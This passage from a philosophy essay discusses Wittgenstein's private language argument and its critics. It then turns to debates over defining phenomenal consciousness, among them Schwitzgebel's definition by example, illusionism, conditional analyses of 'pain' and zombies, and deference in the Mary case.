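So "S" might instead mean the kind of sensation the diarist named on Monday. Many readers have taken Wittgenstein to object that the diarist may misremember Monday's sensation and has no way to check. Critics replied that people who use public words must also rely on memory. Wittgenstein's defenders answered that people can correct each other's memories of public things.

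The philosopher Anthony Kenny showed that this exchange missed the point of the passage. Wittgenstein asks whether the diarist remembers what "S" means, not whether they apply it truly every time. But Kenny's version still relies on the possibility that the diarist remembers wrongly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a person can know something even if they could have been mistaken about it.

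The encyclopedia's own reading does not depend on doubts about memory. The diarist can remember or misremember a connection only if one was made on Monday, and on Monday the diarist only attended to something and made a mark. If this did not settle what would count as using the mark in the same way again, the diarist has no rule to remember or forget.

Wittgenstein makes a similar point in §265 with the example of a train timetable. A traveller unsure of a departure time can try to picture the timetable page, and this helps if the picture is accurate. If there were no real page for the picture to match, the traveller would be like someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true.

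If the worry is about memory, "S" may once have had a meaning that the diarist has since lost, but on the encyclopedia's reading it never had one. That reading is harder to answer, but it depends on the premise that attending to a sensation cannot by itself settle what counts as having the same sensation again. A defender of inward pointing will deny this, because an itch feels a certain way whether or not anyone names it, and "S" could apply to whatever feels that way.

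According to the encyclopedia, Wittgenstein thought this was an illusion, and that even itching gets its identity from a practice that people can share. This is more plausible as a claim about words than about sensations, because it is hard to believe that a baby has no definite sensation until it takes part in such a practice. Two sensations can be alike in some ways and different in others, so a speaker needs some way of deciding which similarities matter for calling a sensation "S".

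Barry Stroud and Marie McGinn defend Wittgenstein by arguing that the diarist has not specified which type of sensation they are naming. *Triangulation and the Private Language Argument* agrees that private naming is impossible but finds this defence insufficient, because people can often define a word by pointing without specifying a type. It traces the mistaken belief in private naming to the idea that pointing is a mental act. If it were, people could point to private things as well as public ones.

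### The manometer and the beetle

In §270 Wittgenstein gives the diary a use. The diarist discovers that whenever they have a particular sensation, a manometer shows that their blood pressure has risen. From then on they can tell without the instrument that their blood pressure is rising.

The entries are now useful, but Wittgenstein denies that this shows the diarist has been recognising the same sensation all along. If the diarist regularly identified the sensation wrongly, the predictions would be just as good, so the supposed mistake makes no difference. He compares the mistake to a knob that looks as if it controls a machine but is only an ornament. "S" now has a meaning, but a public one, something like "the sensation of my blood pressure rising". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that, for all we have been told about its use, "S" might even mean just "blood pressure rising".

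The example shows that the useful part of the practice does not depend on a private standard of sameness. But the diarist could still have other reasons to care about the sensation. If it was pleasant on Monday and sickening on Thursday, the change would matter to the diarist even if the manometer gave the same reading. Wittgenstein would point out that people show pleasure and sickness in their behaviour, so this difference is not private either. The mistake is idle only if it affects nothing the diarist does or says. Daniel Dennett later raised a similar doubt with an example of two coffee tasters.

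The best-known example, in §293, is aimed at people who say they know what "pain" means only from their own case. Imagine that everyone has a box containing something they call a "beetle". Nobody can look into anyone else's box, and everyone says they know what a beetle is only by looking at their own. The boxes might all contain different things, the contents might keep changing, and some boxes might be empty. If "beetle" still has a use in their language, it doesn't name the thing in the box, which "cancels out, whatever it is".

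Wittgenstein argues that if we think of "pain" as the name of a private object, the object drops out of consideration. Since pain obviously matters to what people say about it, he concludes that this is the wrong way to think of the word. Readers sometimes overlook the "if" and take him to mean that pain is irrelevant to the word "pain".

Chalmers can accept much of this. On his account, a person with inverted colour vision means the same thing by the public phrase "red experience" as everyone else, even though their experience has a different quality. But the account assumes that most people in the community share the same quality, and that there is a fact about which quality it is, whereas Wittgenstein's beetle example allows everyone to have something different in their box.

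Lewis could use the beetle against inward pointing without accepting Wittgenstein's conclusion about naming. The contents of the boxes are irrelevant to the meaning of "beetle" because they have no effect on what people do. On Lewis's view, pain causes groaning and the desire for relief. If something in each box regularly made its owner groan, people could use "beetle" to name whatever caused the groaning, even if it differed from box to box. So the example is a problem for a word that gets its meaning from the contents of the box alone, but not for every theory on which "pain" names something inside a person.

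### Early replies

Munz (2024), in *Discussions of a Private Language*, dates the debate to a 1954 symposium between A. J. Ayer and Wittgenstein's friend Rush Rhees, a year after the *Investigations* appeared. Also in 1954, Norman Malcolm published a review that presented Wittgenstein's passages on private language as a proof by contradiction, in which he assumes that there is a private language and deduces that it isn't a language. Stroud, however, denies that Wittgenstein meant to refute anything or to offer a theory linking mental concepts to behavioural criteria. On readings like Stroud's, Wittgenstein invites readers to try to imagine a private language and discover that they have imagined nothing definite.

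*A Case for Private Language* (Asaro, 1994) recounts Ayer's reply, which imagines a Robinson Crusoe shipwrecked before he has learned any language. Ayer thought this Crusoe could still invent words for the things he saw on the island, although nobody was there to correct him. If so, a speaker does not need an actual community. Ayer also doubted that other people provide the independent check that Wittgenstein seemed to want, because a person who accepts a correction relies on their own senses and memory to know what the others said.

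Ayer's Crusoe is a problem for anyone who thinks that language requires actual company. To judge how much else he affects, it helps to separate three claims, as the encyclopedia article *Private Language Problem* does:

- Nobody can use a word with a meaning that no one else could understand, even in principle.
- Nobody can use words for objects that no one else could know about, even in principle.
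- Nobody who has always lived alone can have a language.

Crusoe's words for trees and goats would refute only the claim that a person living alone cannot have a language. Visitors could learn his words, and they refer to things that exist whether or not he is looking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore accepts that Crusoe, unlike the diarist, could have a language.

P. F. Strawson's *Critical notice* (1954) of the *Investigations* separated a strong thesis from a weak one. The strong thesis is that no words name sensations. The weak thesis is that people can have a common language for talking about each other's sensations only under certain conditions, for instance if pains have outward signs. Strawson rejected the strong thesis, accepted the weak one, and thought Wittgenstein wavered between them. Someone who accepts only the weak thesis can still hold that "pain" names a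 feeling, and that wincing and crying make it possible to teach the name.

### Whether a rule needs a check

Later critics have concentrated on the step from "the diarist cannot check" to "nothing is correct". Garrett, in *Wittgenstein's Private Language Arguments*, sets out the argument of §258 as follows:

1. In any language, being right must differ from seeming right.
2. In a private language, they do not differ.
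3. Therefore, there cannot be a private language.

Garrett points out that Wittgenstein supports only a weaker version of the second premise, that the diarist cannot tell the two apart. Some critics object that moving from this to the original premise relies on verificationism, the view that a claim has meaning only if someone could verify it. Garrett thinks this reliance is a fairly minor fault, since it would be odd if a language contained distinctions of meaning that its speakers could never draw.

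His main objection is that the diarist may be able to tell them apart after all. Crispin Wright suggested that the diarist could name many sensations and look for regularities among them. Suppose S1, S2 and S3 have always occurred in that order. If the diarist writes "S1" twice in a row and then has a sensation that is clearly S3, they have a reason to think the second entry should have been "S2".

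Garrett also doubts the first premise. "I have a headache" is meaningful, but it is hard to see how it could seem right to a sincere speaker and be wrong. A defender of Wittgenstein may reply that we also apply "headache" to other people, and mistakes are common there. Garrett answers that this doesn't explain how the first-person use can have a meaning without the distinction between seeming right and being right.

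*Private Language Problem* describes a simpler way for a private speaker to be wrong. They might slip and write "B" for a sensation of the kind they call "A", as an English speaker might say "blue" while meaning "red". According to the article, a speaker must sometimes be able to notice and correct such slips, but there is no reason why other people must be able to. The last speaker of Dalmatian, for example, still spoke a language although nobody was left to correct him.

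Law argues that a person can follow a rule without any means of checking. A prisoner in solitary confinement puts an exclamation mark in his diary on days when he sees a rat. Weeks later, he wonders whether the mark is for days with a rat or days without one. He never wrote down what it meant, and he has nobody to ask. But if he has always used the mark as he first intended, he has been following a rule, and he will follow it again if he marks the next rat.

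Law's example is a convincing reply to the claim that a rule without a check is not a rule, but a weaker reply to the reading on which "S" never had a meaning. The prisoner already had a language and knew what rats were when he introduced his mark, so he had a definite intention to stick to. Wright's suggestion has the same limitation. The diarist can correct "S1" to "S2" only if these signs already stand for kinds of sensation, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy denies that private naming could have given them that role.

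Law also considers Wittgenstein's claim in §257 that naming requires "a great deal of stage-setting in the language", because a bare act of pointing doesn't show what sort of thing the new word is for. Law replies that public language cannot have begun with pointing either, since there was no earlier language to set the stage. It must have started in some other way, and he asks why a private language could not start that way too. A follower of Wittgenstein could answer that public language may have grown out of reactions people share, such as crying when hurt and looking where someone points, and that the private diarist by definition has nothing like this. But public language may also have grown out of abilities each person has independently of others. If people sort tastes and pains into kinds before they can talk, a solitary person might already have some of the stage-setting that naming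 requires.

Law also discusses an argument from Peter Hacker, a leading commentator on Wittgenstein. Hacker argues that to decide whether a new sensation is S, the diarist has to recall the original sample and compare the two. But to recall the right sample, they must already know which of their past sensations was S. Law replies that Wittgenstein denied that people need a mental sample to pick out a red flower. If they can recognise red without a sample, perhaps the diarist can recognise S the same way.

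### Kripke's sceptical reading

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke presented the argument as part of a much wider problem. Someone who has learned to add has done only a finite number of sums, such as 7 + 14 = 21. These sums fit addition, but they also fit any number of other rules that give different answers for sums the person hasn't done. Kripke's Wittgenstein asks what makes it true that the person meant addition by "plus" and not one of these rules, and he concludes that no fact about the person does.

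Kripke compares the view he finds in Wittgenstein with David Hume's treatment of causation. Hume thought that when people say one event caused another, they rely on a pattern of similar events, not on a link they can find in the single case. Kripke's Wittgenstein likewise says that we can call someone an adder if the community judges that they have passed its tests for using "plus". This rules out a private language at once, because nobody else could test the diarist's use of "S".

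This view creates a serious problem for public language, because it implies that no fact about a speaker settles what they mean by "plus", "pain" or anything else. Public words differ from "S" only because a community has conditions under which it lets people say that someone means something by a word. Garrett's objection to equating correct use with agreement applies here, since a whole community should be able to use a word wrongly. Functional definitions would be no safer than inward pointing. Lewis defines "pain" with words such as "injury" and "causes", and on this view no fact about him settles what he meant by those.

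The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that Kripke misreads Wittgenstein. Wittgenstein states the paradox about rules in §201 and immediately says it rests on a misunderstanding. If he had already ruled out private language by appealing to the community, he would not have needed the diary argument. Kripke did not claim that the sceptic in his book was the historical Wittgenstein. Readers can therefore reject the sceptical view of meaning and still find the diary argument persuasive.

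### Naming a new sensation in a shared language

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the diarist in Wittgenstein's §258 is something like a soul with no public mental life, trying to name a sensation in a "conceptual vacuum". It says that some commentators are mistaken to read the passage as being about an ordinary speaker with an unfamiliar sensation. An example of such a speaker would be an English-speaking patient who notices a buzzing in one heel that she can't describe well, so she calls it "S" and writes the letter in her diary whenever it comes back.

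The patient already knows that "S" is a word for a bodily sensation, which can be faint or strong, lasts for a time, and might return. In Wittgenstein's phrase, the existing language shows the post where the new word is stationed. The patient is entitled to use the word "sensation", but the private diarist isn't, because, as Wittgenstein remarks in §261, it belongs to our common language.

The patient gives "S" its meaning by attending inwardly, but this doesn't make the meaning private. Hacker's chapter *Private Ostensive Definition* (2024) compares the idea of a private language to a three-legged stool. The legs are the ideas that only I can have my experiences, that only I can know about them, and that I can name them by pointing inwardly. The patient needs only the third, and only in a form that relies on a shared language. Her doctor might produce the same buzzing in his own heel by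 pressing on a nerve, and learn to use "S" himself. Wittgenstein allows for something similar in §288, where he imagines explaining "pain" by pricking someone with a pin and saying that this is what pain is. The learner has to feel the prick, and his later use of the word shows whether he has understood.

The patient may still have no way to check that today's buzzing is the same as last week's. But her position is like that of Law's prisoner. She had a definite intention when she introduced the sign, because her language settled what sort of thing she was naming and her experience settled which one. She can use the sign as she intended, or fail to, without being able to prove which she has done. Wittgenstein's argument therefore gives no good reason to say that she has named nothing.

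The argument counts against Russell, who thought that a speaker needed only to be acquainted with a thing to understand its name fully. It counts less against Chalmers, because Mary already has the concepts of colour and experience when she leaves her room and can place R among them.

Inverted Mary is a less clear case. She and Mary use every word the same way and have the same stage-setting, yet Chalmers holds that Mary has the concept R and Inverted Mary has G. For Wittgenstein this difference would be another beetle, with no place in the language. The diary argument would refute Chalmers only if every difference in meaning had to be one that could show up in use, and the critics have given good reasons to doubt that.

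The argument also leaves open where the stage-setting comes from. Someone who tried to get the general concept of sensation by pointing inward would be back in the diarist's position, with no established role for the word. Papineau ran into a related difficulty when he asked where the general concept of experience comes from. Wittgenstein would trace the concept of sensation to the natural expressions of sensation and the practice built on them, while an analytic functionalist would say that a speaker has the concept by knowing what sensations typically do. If either of them is right, even a word that the patient introduces by attending to her heel gets part of its meaning from something other than her attention.

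## Definitions by example and conditional definitions

The patient who names the buzzing in her heel can already use the word "sensation" to say what sort of thing she is naming. Philosophers who introduce the most general phenomenal terms, such as "phenomenal" itself, have no broader word that everyone accepts. If they explain phenomenal states as private, nonphysical, or having a certain causal role, they build a disputed theory into the word. Some have therefore tried to teach the word with examples and leave the nature of the examples for later. Others let the reference of words like "pain" depend on what the world turns out to contain.

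### Schwitzgebel's examples

Schwitzgebel wrote *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage* in reply to the philosopher Keith Frankish, who defends illusionism, the view that experiences only seem to have phenomenal properties. Frankish had presented realists with a dilemma. If they define phenomenal consciousness as nonphysical or infallibly known, it probably doesn't exist. If they drop these commitments, they may be left with little more than a tendency to make certain judgments. Schwitzgebel wanted a definition that avoids dubious commitments but still picks out something puzzling.

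He first rejects three familiar kinds of definition. We can define "rectangle" by its component concepts, but he thinks the concept of phenomenal consciousness is too basic to have components. Even if some analysis of it is correct, adopting one now would beg the question against researchers who reject it. A functional definition, like that of a heart as the organ that pumps blood, has a similar drawback as a starting point, because researchers disagree about what causal role consciousness has, if any. Some functional definition could still be correct. Synonyms such as "qualia" or "stream of experience" don't help either, because Frankish can raise the same dilemma about each.

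Schwitzgebel's positive examples include sensory experiences, such as whatever you are seeing now, the swarm of colours that appears when you press your palms against your closed eyes, the taste of a drink and the pain of a headache. He adds mental images, such as a picture of the Eiffel Tower or the tune of "Happy Birthday" in your head, and vivid emotions, such as sudden fear after a near-accident on the road. He also includes dreams, and conscious thoughts and desires such as thinking "what a jerk!" or craving a dessert. Other people's experiences of these kinds count too.

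Some of the negative examples are bodily processes, such as fingernail growth, fat absorption in your intestines and the release of growth hormones. Others are mental. You presumably don't experience your disposition to answer "twenty-four" to "six times four", or your standing intention to stop for lunch at 11:45, until someone mentions them. You also don't experience a picture that appears for a few milliseconds before another display masks it, even if the picture later affects what you do.

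Schwitzgebel uses "phenomenal consciousness" for whichever feature is most obvious, to people's everyday understanding of the mind, among those that belong to all the positive examples and to none of the negative ones. The word "obvious" matters because the examples share many other features. They might all involve information that is available to a central workspace in the brain, but he doesn't mean that feature. Similarly, when he draws rectangles to show his eight-year-old daughter what a rectangle is, he might put them all on the left of the page. She could conclude that a rectangle has to be on the left, but he can rely on her not to.

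Schwitzgebel's definition by example partly answers Wittgenstein's complaint about bare pointing. The private diarist has one sensation and nothing to show which similarities matter, whereas Schwitzgebel's reader already speaks a public language, has many varied examples and contrasting cases, and tends to group things as other people do. The clause about the most obvious feature works like a reference-fixing description, since it picks out a feature without implying that being obvious is part of what consciousness is.

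Schwitzgebel adds that the definition must leave room to wonder about unclear cases. Researchers disagree about whether people constantly feel their feet in their shoes or only when they attend to them, and about whether a snail feels anything when somebody touches its eyestalk. The definition would settle the snail's case in advance if "phenomenal consciousness" meant sensitivity to stimuli, which the snail has, or reportability through sophisticated introspection, which it lacks.

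The wondering can end when someone works out the answer. For example, a person can wonder where the curve y = x² − 2x + 2 crosses the x-axis until they work out that it never does, because y = (x − 1)² + 1 is never less than 1. Schwitzgebel therefore allows that a clever argument could show, or may already have shown, that consciousness is something functional. Even an analytic functionalist can accept his definition, provided that the functional analysis is not obvious. Lewis could meet this condition, since he came to think that the principles behind mental terms are as hard to state as those of grammar.

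The definition still assumes that a single obvious category fits the examples and that this category is not empty, broken or a hodgepodge. Schwitzgebel doesn't assume that experiences are simple, ineffable, private or nonphysical, and he suspects that none of these is true of all experiences. He compares his method with teaching someone the word "pink" by showing them a pink pen, a pink shirt and pictures of pink things, along with some pale blue and orange things for contrast. It would be odd for the learner to demand a metaphysical theory of pink before agreeing that some things are pink.

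### Whether an illusionist can accept the definition

Frankish (2016), in *Not Disillusioned*, accepts Schwitzgebel's definition but denies that it refutes his illusionism. He says illusionists never doubted that headaches and dreams exist, or that people can recognise them by introspection. They can also agree that the positive examples share a feature. On his account, these states have introspectable properties that dispose people to judge the states phenomenal in a stronger sense. He denies only that anything is phenomenal in that stronger sense.

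Frankish thinks people acquire the stronger concept through a "phenomenality language game". They attend to how pain feels or how coffee smells, ask where the colour of an after-image is, and imagine zombies. They also learn from science that colours are really "in" us, and hear that phenomenal properties are ineffable and private. The philosopher Pete Mandik objects that "phenomenal" has no clear content, because people who try to define it do so circularly, through synonyms. Frankish thinks the concept has enough content that it is worth denying that anything fits it, though he doesn't claim it is fully coherent.

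So inward pointing is only one way people learn the term. Frankish says that illusionists can point inward too, although they take the objects they identify to be "merely intentional", meaning that the objects exist only as things people represent, like characters in a story.

He also explains how a concept can track something real while misrepresenting it, using an example from the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey. Solid objects called Gregundra look like a Penrose triangle, which is an impossible figure. People who see a Gregundrum as an impossible triangle are badly wrong about its shape, but they can use this mistaken impression to tell Gregundra from other objects. Gregundra may have nothing in common except that they produce the illusion. If phenomenal concepts work this way, a person who points inward at a pain does pick out a state, but is wrong about what it is like.

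Schwitzgebel had already said that he did not mean a disposition to make judgments about experience. A snail presumably makes no such judgments, so if "consciousness" meant this disposition, nobody could wonder whether snails are conscious. But Frankish can reply that he is offering a theory of the shared feature, not a definition of the word. People could once wonder whether a liquid without hydrogen might be water, and chemists later settled the question by analysing water. This reply seems right, and it leaves the definition neutral between realists and illusionists. Frankish values this neutrality because it gives the two sides a shared description of what they are trying to explain.

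Kammerer (2025), in *Defining consciousness and denying its existence*, describes a dilemma for illusionists. A loaded definition of consciousness makes it attractive to deny that consciousness exists, but realists may complain that they never meant anything so extravagant. An innocent definition seems to make the denial unattractive. Kammerer argues that illusionists should choose the innocent definition anyway, because the concept people get from it is "explicitly innocent but implicitly loaded". He thinks this concept captures what realists mean and still makes illusionism attractive. He also advises illusionists not to redefine their terms just to call themselves realists.

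A definition of "witch" could be loaded in this way. Suppose villagers who believe in witchcraft teach the word by pointing out several women and contrasting them with others. They state no theory of magic, but the learner will take the obvious shared feature to be magical power, which none of the women has. Schwitzgebel would say that headaches and dreams do share a feature that fingernail growth lacks. He also accepts that features present in all the examples may enter the definition indirectly, and worries only about features that the examples lack. Kammerer claims that the concept includes features that the examples lack. Leaving theory out of the list doesn't answer him, because his claim is about what people take the examples to have in common.

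### Whether the dispute is about words

In *Illusionism and Definitions of Phenomenal Consciousness*, Niikawa (2021) tries to find out what illusionists and their opponents disagree about. He takes the standard definition, on which a state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, and considers what each part of Frankish's language game might add. In each case he asks whether anyone can reasonably doubt that the term refers to something, where reasonable doubt requires a good reason to think that it does not.

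| What the definition mentions | Is there reason to doubt that anything fits it? | Niikawa's reason |
|---|---|---|
| What it is like to be in the state | No | Even illusionists agree that people feel something when they have a headache |
| Inner ostension | No | Both sides accept that there is something to attend to in a migraine |
| A difference from physical and functional properties | Yes | It conflicts with physicalism |
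| An apparent difference from those properties | No | Illusionists accept the appearance and try to explain it |
| Colours, tastes and smells as we experience them | No | People plainly experience them |
| Being ineffable, intrinsic or radically private | Yes | Many realists also reject these claims |
| Having a feeling whenever one seems to have one | Disputed | Illusionists object only if the feeling must also be nonphysical, ineffable or the like |

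Niikawa uses "inner ostension" to mean inward pointing, as when someone with a severe pain on one side of the head attends to it and calls that kind of pain a "baking headache". Which experiences the word covers might depend on how experiences really divide into kinds, or on which ones the speaker can recognise as similar. Niikawa leaves this open.

He concludes that the dispute is terminological. Illusionists define phenomenal consciousness as something different from anything physical or functional, while their opponents define it without that difference. Neither side notices, because the term can be characterised in so many ways. But he thinks the choice of definition still matters. Illusionists can say that philosophers introduced the term through cases like Mary's, and that "consciousness" would be enough if the term didn't imply a difference from the physical. Their opponents can say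 that the special term is useful because it makes clear that they are not defining consciousness functionally.

The table's entry for inner ostension looks too simple. Niikawa sees no reason for an illusionist to deny that a person attending to a migraine is attending to something. But according to Frankish, the objects people identify by attending inward are merely intentional, meaning that they are represented but don't exist. A person who says "this" might mean the state they are in, which Frankish accepts is real, or the quality it seems to have, which he thinks is not. If they mean the quality, illusionists and their opponents disagree about what exists as well as about what a word means.

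### Balog's argument against illusionism

Balog (2023), in *The Abolition of Phenomena*, thinks people can know without waiting for science that "strong" illusionism is false. This is the view that there is nothing it is like to feel sad or smell lavender. She does not object to "weak" illusionists, who say only that people tend to think, wrongly, that experiences are nonphysical or ineffable.

Balog's argument starts from the view that an experience is part of the concept a person uses when attending to it. If so, nobody can apply the concept in this way without having the experience, but illusionists need the two to be separable. She says an illusionist speaking in the first person has to claim awareness of a present experience, q, and also deny that q exists. The illusionist might instead say, "I am aware of what appears to be q but q doesn't exist." Balog answers that the thinker can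 only form the phrase "what appears to be q" through awareness of an experience, and that an experience that appears to be q is q. She regards this as a special case of Descartes's certainty that he is thinking. She calls it a priori in a loose sense, because it requires no evidence beyond the experience itself.

Balog also says that people understand Schwitzgebel's definition only because they have already used phenomenal concepts in introspection. On her view, the examples direct people's attention to something they can already think about. Someone influenced by Wittgenstein would say that the public practice comes first and people learn to pick out experiences by taking part in it.

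She concedes that if physicalism is true, someone could restate illusionism in terms of functions and processes, and that the restated claim would not be a priori false. She doesn't think this helps illusionists. "Water is not H2O" is not a priori false either, but it expresses the same proposition as "water is not water", which is a priori false. This comparison works only if the two statements of illusionism also express the same proposition. Illusionists will deny that they do, because they think the functional description describes a representation of q, not q itself.

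Balog also asks how people could have concepts of properties that nothing has. People can put together the concept of a unicorn from concepts of real things, but phenomenal concepts seem too simple for that. If they refer to such properties, it is a mystery how they do so. If they refer to nothing, she says, they would be "meaningless mental junk", which they don't appear to be.

Replying to similar objections that Balog raised in 2016, Frankish admits that explaining the content of phenomenal concepts will be a major challenge. But he suspects that the concepts are more complex than they seem. People with pain asymbolia recognise pains but don't find them unpleasant, which suggests that the ordinary concept of pain may have an emotional component that theirs lacks. He adds that realists who appeal to acquaintance have not explained how acquaintance works either.

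Balog's argument gives good reason to think that a person who attends to a pain is attending to something. It gives less reason to think that the pain has the quality it seems to have, because it relies on the assumption that experiences are as they seem, which strong illusionists reject. They still have to explain how the pain comes to seem that way.

### Concepts that rule out an explanation

Rosenthal and Weisberg (2025), in *Concepts and definitions of consciousness*, trace many of these disputes to the concept of consciousness a theorist starts with. They call a concept inscrutable if it implies that we can explain consciousness only in rough synonyms for it, and scrutable if it allows other explanations. They class the concepts used by Block and Chalmers, among others, as inscrutable.

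Rosenthal and Weisberg then ask what could justify using an inscrutable concept. Some philosophers say that experience reveals the whole nature of conscious states, but they reply that the feeling of pain could be essential to conscious pain without revealing pain's underlying nature. Introspection is limited and sometimes wrong. To judge cases like Mary's, people must imagine a completed science, which Rosenthal and Weisberg think nobody can do, so people's reactions may only reflect how little is known now. They also think that everyday talk of what an experience is like doesn't commit anyone to an inscrutable concept.

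Schwitzgebel's concept is scrutable by this standard, but some scrutable concepts settle more about consciousness in advance. The "reflexive" concept starts from the observation that people are unaware of being in nonconscious mental states, and it treats a conscious state as one that the person is aware of being in. This concept suits experiments, because evidence that someone is aware of a state is good evidence that the state is conscious. But Schwitzgebel wanted to leave open whether consciousness always involves awareness of oneself as conscious.

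The classification also seems to count too quickly against concepts that come from inward pointing. People may be unable to define such a concept in other terms even though science can explain what it refers to. Block, whose concept Rosenthal and Weisberg consider inscrutable, has defended the possibility that the feeling a person picks out by pointing inward is physical.

### One word, two possible referents

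In 2002 and 2003, John Hawthorne, Robert Stalnaker and David Braddon-Mitchell independently proposed another way to leave the nature of experience open. According to their conditional analysis, what a phenomenal term refers to depends on whether the actual world contains suitable nonphysical states. Majeed, in *A Priori Conditionals and the Conceivability of Zombies*, states the analysis for the word "qualia". For "pain" it would be:

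1. If the actual world contains nonphysical states of the relevant kind, "pain" rigidly names them.
2. If it contains none, "pain" names whatever occupies the pain role.

A nonphysical state is of the relevant kind if it fits what dualists say about feelings, for example that experience reveals the state's essential nature. The pain role could come from common sense or scientific psychology, so both analytic and empirical functionalists can use the analysis. Its defenders say people can know both conditionals a priori. Stalnaker claims that we don't know whether the physical truths about our experiences are all the truths about them but, as Majeed notes, he does not explicitly call phenomenal concepts conditional.

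To see how the analysis works, imagine two worlds with exactly the same physical facts. In both, Anna burns her hand, and a neural state makes her cry out and want relief. In world A, a nonphysical feeling accompanies the neural state. World B contains nothing nonphysical. Whether Anna is in pain in each of them depends on which one our own world resembles:

| If our world is like | "Pain" names | Anna in world A | Anna in world B | Are zombies possible? |
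|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | The nonphysical feeling | In pain | Not in pain | Yes |
| World B | Whatever occupies the pain role | In pain | In pain | No |

In the first row, "pain" rigidly names a feeling that is missing from world B, so Anna is a zombie there. In the second row, the neural state occupies the pain role in both worlds, so she is in pain in both, although in world A she also has a nonphysical state. Nobody can tell by reasoning alone which row describes our situation, so nobody can rule out the possibility of zombies that way. Someone can accept this and still believe that our world is purely physical, in which case zombies are impossible.

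On the usual version, "pain" is not rigid in the second row, because functionalists want to allow for pain in creatures with a different physical make-up. This brings back Lewis's problem with Block's hollow head full of little men. If our world turned out to be purely physical, the head would be in pain as long as one of its states occupied the pain role. Majeed says physicalists who don't want this result can let "pain" rigidly name the state that actually occupies the role.

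### Which zombies people can conceive of

Chalmers's argument against physicalism starts from the claim that zombies are conceivable, meaning that even ideal reasoning could not rule them out. He infers that they are possible and that physicalism is therefore false. The conditional analysis gives physicalists two ways to resist this argument.

Braddon-Mitchell denies that zombies are strictly conceivable. Suppose that our world contains only certain physical facts, and that some state occupies the pain role. By the second conditional, that state is pain, so it would be contradictory to suppose that our world is like this but contains no pain. We can conceive only that zombies are possible, because our world might be like world A. Braddon-Mitchell thinks people confuse conceiving that zombies are possible with conceiving of zombies.

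In the other reply, which Majeed attributes to Hawthorne and Stalnaker, we no longer suppose that our world contains only the physical facts. We can then conceive that those facts hold and that Anna is not in pain. This is coherent only if the world we are imagining contains nonphysical feelings somewhere, perhaps in other people. Otherwise "pain" would name whatever occupies the pain role, and Anna would be in pain. If our world is purely physical, what we are conceiving is impossible. So for words defined conditionally, conceivability does not guarantee possibility. Majeed thinks that such words are rare and that conceivability may still be a good guide elsewhere.

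In *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*, Chalmers objects that neither reply undermines the intuition he relies on. He finds it conceivable that our own world is purely physical and that nobody in it feels anything. He agrees that this differs from conceiving that zombies are possible, but says it seems just as coherent after the distinction is drawn. The philosopher Torin Alter supports him with a comparison. Someone might think they can imagine the planet Hesperus existing without itself, when they are really imagining that Hesperus is not the last heavenly body visible in the morning. They stop thinking they can imagine the first once someone explains the difference, but Alter says zombies still seem conceivable after such an explanation.

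Majeed replies that Alter is only reporting his own intuition, and that people can be wrong about exactly what they find conceivable. He adds that anyone who accepts the second conditional as a priori need not accommodate an intuition that contradicts it. This is fair, but it makes the analysis less attractive, because its supporters had recommended it as a way for physicalists to keep the zombie intuition, and here they have to explain that intuition away.

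### What an oracle would show

The main evidence for the second conditional comes from how people would react to learning that dualism is false. Hawthorne imagines an oracle who tells you that the world contains no nonphysical states. He thinks you would still be convinced that you sometimes feel pain, and would count as pain whatever plays the pain role. Braddon-Mitchell points out that philosophers who give up dualism usually look for a physicalist account of qualia rather than conclude that there are none.

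Chalmers and Alter agree that people would react this way but explain it differently. You know from experience that you feel pain, and you are more certain of this than of any philosophical theory about pain. You still have this knowledge when you listen to the oracle, so your reaction might reveal what you already know about your experiences rather than what "pain" means. Similarly, someone who knows that a cake has disappeared from a plate will accept that if Tom didn't eat it, somebody else did. They accept this because they know that the cake is gone, not because of what the words mean.

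Chalmers also appeals to Mary. He argues that if the second conditional were a priori, someone who knew all the physical facts, and knew that there were no others, could work out what it is like to see red, which he finds implausible. Majeed answers that Jackson never said that Mary knows there are no other facts, so Chalmers is relying on a new intuition that needs its own support. Majeed thinks that simply asserting this intuition, or the one about zombies, begs the question.

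Majeed's own argument relies on the difference between considering a world as actual and considering it as counterfactual. What a concept picks out in a world considered as actual does not depend on which world is actual, so people must be able to know it a priori. He says everyone in the debate accepts the second conditional, that if there are no nonphysical states, pains are physical. So if this conditional is true, it must be true a priori.

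The cake example suggests what is wrong with this. Chalmers and Alter can accept the conditional because they already know that there are pains. If we set that knowledge aside, it doesn't follow that a purely physical world would contain anything deserving the name "pain". Majeed is more convincing when he says that philosophers can't discover the ordinary concept by consulting only their own, and that finding out what other people mean would take polling.

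Illusionists are a partial test of Hawthorne's prediction, since they already believe what the oracle would tell them. As the prediction implies, Frankish continues to say that people are in pain and that they are conscious in the innocent sense. But he says that nothing is phenomenal, instead of applying the word to whatever plays the role. So the conditional analysis may fit "pain" much better than "phenomenal", which, on his account, people learn partly by imagining zombies.

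## Whether description can replace having the experience

If inward pointing gives a phenomenal term its meaning, someone who has never had the experience lacks part of that meaning. Analytic functionalists hold instead that a functional definition gives the term its meaning, so that person could learn all of it from books and conversation. The definition must fit only one kind of experience, though, because a description that fits both seeing red and seeing green cannot be the whole meaning of "looks red".

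### Borrowing a concept from other speakers

People often talk successfully about things they only partly understand. The philosopher Tyler Burge imagined a patient who believes he has arthritis in his thigh. The patient has misunderstood the word, since arthritis is a disease of the joints. We still credit him with a false belief about arthritis, because he uses the word as a member of a community that includes doctors, and he would accept their correction.

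In 2009, Derek Ball and Michael Tye applied this idea to Mary, as Yousofipour recounts in *The Constitutive Nature of Phenomenal Concepts and the Limits of Externalism* (2026). Mary belongs to a community whose members talk about seeing red, and she can use their words while deferring to them, as the patient defers to doctors. So while still in her room, she already has the concept of phenomenal redness. Ball and Tye aimed this argument at physicalists who say she gains a new concept when she leaves. If she had the concept all along, those physicalists must explain what she learns in another way or deny that she learns anything.

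Torin Alter and Gabriel Rabin reply that Mary has the concept in her room but has not mastered it. Chalmers similarly describes her new way of representing the experience as "non-deferential (with mastery)" in a set of slides, *Reflections on Phenomenal Concepts*.

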